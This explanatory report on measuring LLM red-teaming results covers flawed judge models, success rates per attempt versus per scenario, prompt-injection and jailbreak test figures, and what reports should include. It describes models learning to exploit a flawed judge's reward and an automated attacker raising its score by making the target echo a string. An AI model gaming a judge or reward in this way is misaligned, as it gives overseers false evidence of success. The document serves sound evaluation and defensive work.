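Suppose the garden shop replaces its exact search for the discount code with a language model that judges whether a reply reveals a code. The judge accepts every real code, no refusals, and 60% of the plausible codes that the chatbot sometimes invents. At first, 5% of attacks get the real code, 5% get an invented one and the rest get refusals, so the measured success rate is 8%. The analyst notices which messages tend to produce codes and writes a strategy that encourages such messages. Now 80% of attacks get an invented code, while 5% still get the real one. The measured rate rises to 53%, but the chatbot is no easier to break than before.

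The analyst's lesson and the final score are wrong in the same direction, so the score seems to confirm the lesson. Testing the strategy on new secrets can expose the winner's curse, but it wouldn't reveal this problem, because the judge would make the same mistake there.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) demonstrates this kind of exploitation in a controlled setting, where a model trains on maths problems with the judge's verdict as its only reward. Exploitation is measured by comparing the share of answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge with the same share at the start of training. One judge was deliberately flawed so that it accepted any answer outside the usual answer box. A model that had been prepared to give some answers of this type began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after about 300 of them had earned a reward. A model without this preparation gave only five such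 answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw. A flaw in the judge therefore does the most damage when the search encounters it repeatedly. An analyst might need fewer examples, since it can write a strategy after reading a single success.

Automated attackers also learn to exploit flawed scores. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes one that learned to raise its score by repeating a string until the target echoed it.

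A judge can also credit an attack with the wrong achievement. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that trains an attacker against the safeguards of financial chatbots. The researchers picked out 274 attacks that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted as successes with written explanations that looked doubtful. One author reviewed them and found that none had achieved its goal. In the shop, a similar judge might record a success for extracting the discount code when the reply had revealed the supplier's name instead.

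In each of these 274 cases, the attacker was rewarded for something it hadn't done. The cases don't show how common the error is, because the researchers went looking for them. They also don't show that the attacker had learned to exploit the error, as Liu, Kemik and colleagues point out.

### A separate judge for the final score

The simplest protection is to use one judge during the search and another for the final result. The second judge should use a different model and, if possible, a different method. If the shop's loop has learned to produce invented codes, an exact search for the real code will reject all of them.

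Another language model may not be independent enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that one judge classified 6,642 replies to attacks as harmful, but people who labelled the same replies found only 1,437 of them harmful. These figures come from the paper's counts, because the percentages printed beside them are swapped. Many of the attacks came from methods that make many attempts per request, up to 10,000 in one case, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

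Four other judges then classified a selection of these replies, half of them harmful and half harmless, and did little better than guessing. They may do better on ordinary replies, because the original judge had already removed the obvious refusals from this set. But a red team also has to verify replies that have already passed its first judge. The four judges also tended to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among such judges gives less protection against errors than their number suggests. One had an accuracy of 59% overall but only 30% on replies that all the others had misjudged.

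Agreement with the first judge is a poor way to choose the second. Liu, Kemik and colleagues trained a small model on Opus's verdicts and raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%, but it may have copied Opus's mistakes too. Another model, Jev, agreed with Opus only 80% of the time but rejected 223 of the 274 known false successes. Jev was stricter in general, rejecting about a third of all the successes Opus had recorded, but it rejected the false ones at a much higher rate.

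A judge may also agree with human labels less often on a wider set of cases than on the ones used to check it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small set of software projects, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set. A red team faces a similar problem if it checks its judge before the search begins, because the loop may later produce kinds of replies that the check didn't cover. Gautam and colleagues' check of AutoRISE's judges had this weakness.

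Some red teams send only the apparent successes to the second judge. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful goals, had a panel of three models review every apparent success. This removes false successes but can't recover real ones that the first judge missed. If the search stops at the first apparent success, it can also understate what an attacker could do, because the goal counts as unbroken when the second judge rejects that reply, even though the next attempt might have worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted replies per goal. People also need to read some of the replies the first judge rejected to estimate how many successes it missed.

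### What developers report

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a good example of reporting more than one success rate. The company hired the security firm Gray Swan to attack Beam, its open model, with an automated attacker called Shade. Each scenario had a specific harmful aim, and Shade could make up to 200 attempts at it. The report gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

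These two measures give quite different impressions. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area, yet Shade found a working attack in most scenarios for cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, and in fewer than half for biology and chemistry. Both results can be true because one success in 200 attempts, or 0.5%, is enough to break a scenario. Reflection AI says the share of successful attempts reflects how often an attack works, not whether the model can be broken. An attacker who can keep trying all day poses a different threat from one who might try only once.

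The share of broken scenarios is more sensitive to judge errors. If a judge wrongly accepted one failed attempt in 1,000, a scenario with 200 failed attempts would have an 18% chance of counting as broken. Reflection AI compared its own refusal judge with human labels on 600 replies and found 91.5% agreement, but different judges scored Shade's attacks.

Other developers report different measures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers figures OpenAI published in August 2026. Attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they came directly from the user. Attacks hidden in material the model read succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% on the smaller Luna. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure the chance of a breach in a real product. If every scenario had a 3.77% chance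 per attempt, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 54% of the time, but the published averages don't show how the risk varies between scenarios. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol.

VentureBeat compared disclosures from three developers and found that only Anthropic had published success rates for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200. These are more useful than a single rate because readers can check the rate for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make, and can see whether the success rate levels off or keeps rising with more attempts.

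### What a failed search leaves open

A confirmed successful attack proves that the target has a weakness. A failed search is much weaker evidence of safety, because it shows only that one attacker didn't find a weakness with the methods and budget it had.

Part of this uncertainty is statistical. If an attack fails on all of $n$ independent tries, the 95% upper limit on its success probability is

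$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Reflection AI tested a defence that tells Beam to ignore instructions in the material it reads. None of the 560 attacks in one set succeeded. If all 560 had the same chance of success, that chance could still be about 0.5%, and 200 such attacks would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Reflection AI warns that a rate of 0.00% means only that it observed no successes.

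The limit also applies only to the attacks tried. All 560 used the same message, and an attacker who studies the defence might write a better one. Even without the defence, this message succeeded only 3 to 4% of the time in Reflection AI's two sets of tests. Shade, which could adapt its attacks, found a successful attack in most prompt-injection scenarios. The scenarios and surrounding software also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

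Two other tests in the Beam report show how much the success rate can depend on the search. In the static test, models continued prepared records of an agent's work from a point where the next step would be harmful. In the dynamic test, an attacking model had up to 15 turns to lead the agent towards a harmful goal and could adapt to the agent's replies.

| Model | Harmful compliance, static test | Harmful compliance, dynamic test |
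|---|---|---|
| Beam | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Inkling 1T | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 4.4% |

These four models would seem equally safe on the static test. The increase isn't due to the attacker alone, because the tests used different scenarios and the dynamic one could count a single step towards the goal as a failure even if the model later refused. But the static result couldn't rule out harmful behaviour in longer interactions.

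A low success rate can also mean that the target isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. In one of Reflection AI's prompt-injection tests, attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded 4.6% of the time, but the model completed 22% of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. Reflection AI says the low attack success rate is partly due to the model failing to act at all. An agent's attack success rate is therefore easier to interpret alongside the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

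### What a report should include

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the quantity first and then designing the test to measure it. Nguyen and colleagues add a detailed list of what researchers should record. For a system with an analyst, the most important items are:

- **Tries per goal.** The report should give the share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals broken within a stated number of tries, preferably for several numbers. It should also say how often the unaltered request succeeds with the same number of tries.
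- **Target settings.** These include the model version, hidden instructions, filters, temperature and amount of reasoning. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that its safety tests use the lowest reasoning settings available in the product, because those cover most use. Readers then know that the results may not apply to higher settings.
- **Judge.** Readers need the definition of success, the judge's model and instructions, and its error rates on replies from this target and this attack. The report should also say whether the same judge guided the search.
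- **Search budget.** The total should include practice attacks, discarded strategies and the analyst's own computation, as well as the queries in the final test. It should also say when the search stopped and how many complete runs there were.
- **Held-out results.** The main figure should come from goals and trials that played no part in choosing the strategy.

For the garden shop, a short report could describe a test on 20 new secrets that the loop had never attacked, each placed in a copy of the chatbot with its normal settings. The final strategy might succeed on 4% of 1,000 attempts and extract 7 of the 20 secrets within 50 tries each, while asking directly 50 times extracts 2. The report would also state that a reply counts as a success if it contains the exact secret, and that the loop used 2,000 queries to develop the strategy. The developer could repeat this test after changing the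 chatbot to see whether that strategy had become less effective. The developer would also have to run the loop again to find out whether the new version was harder to attack in general, because the analyst might find a different strategy that works better.
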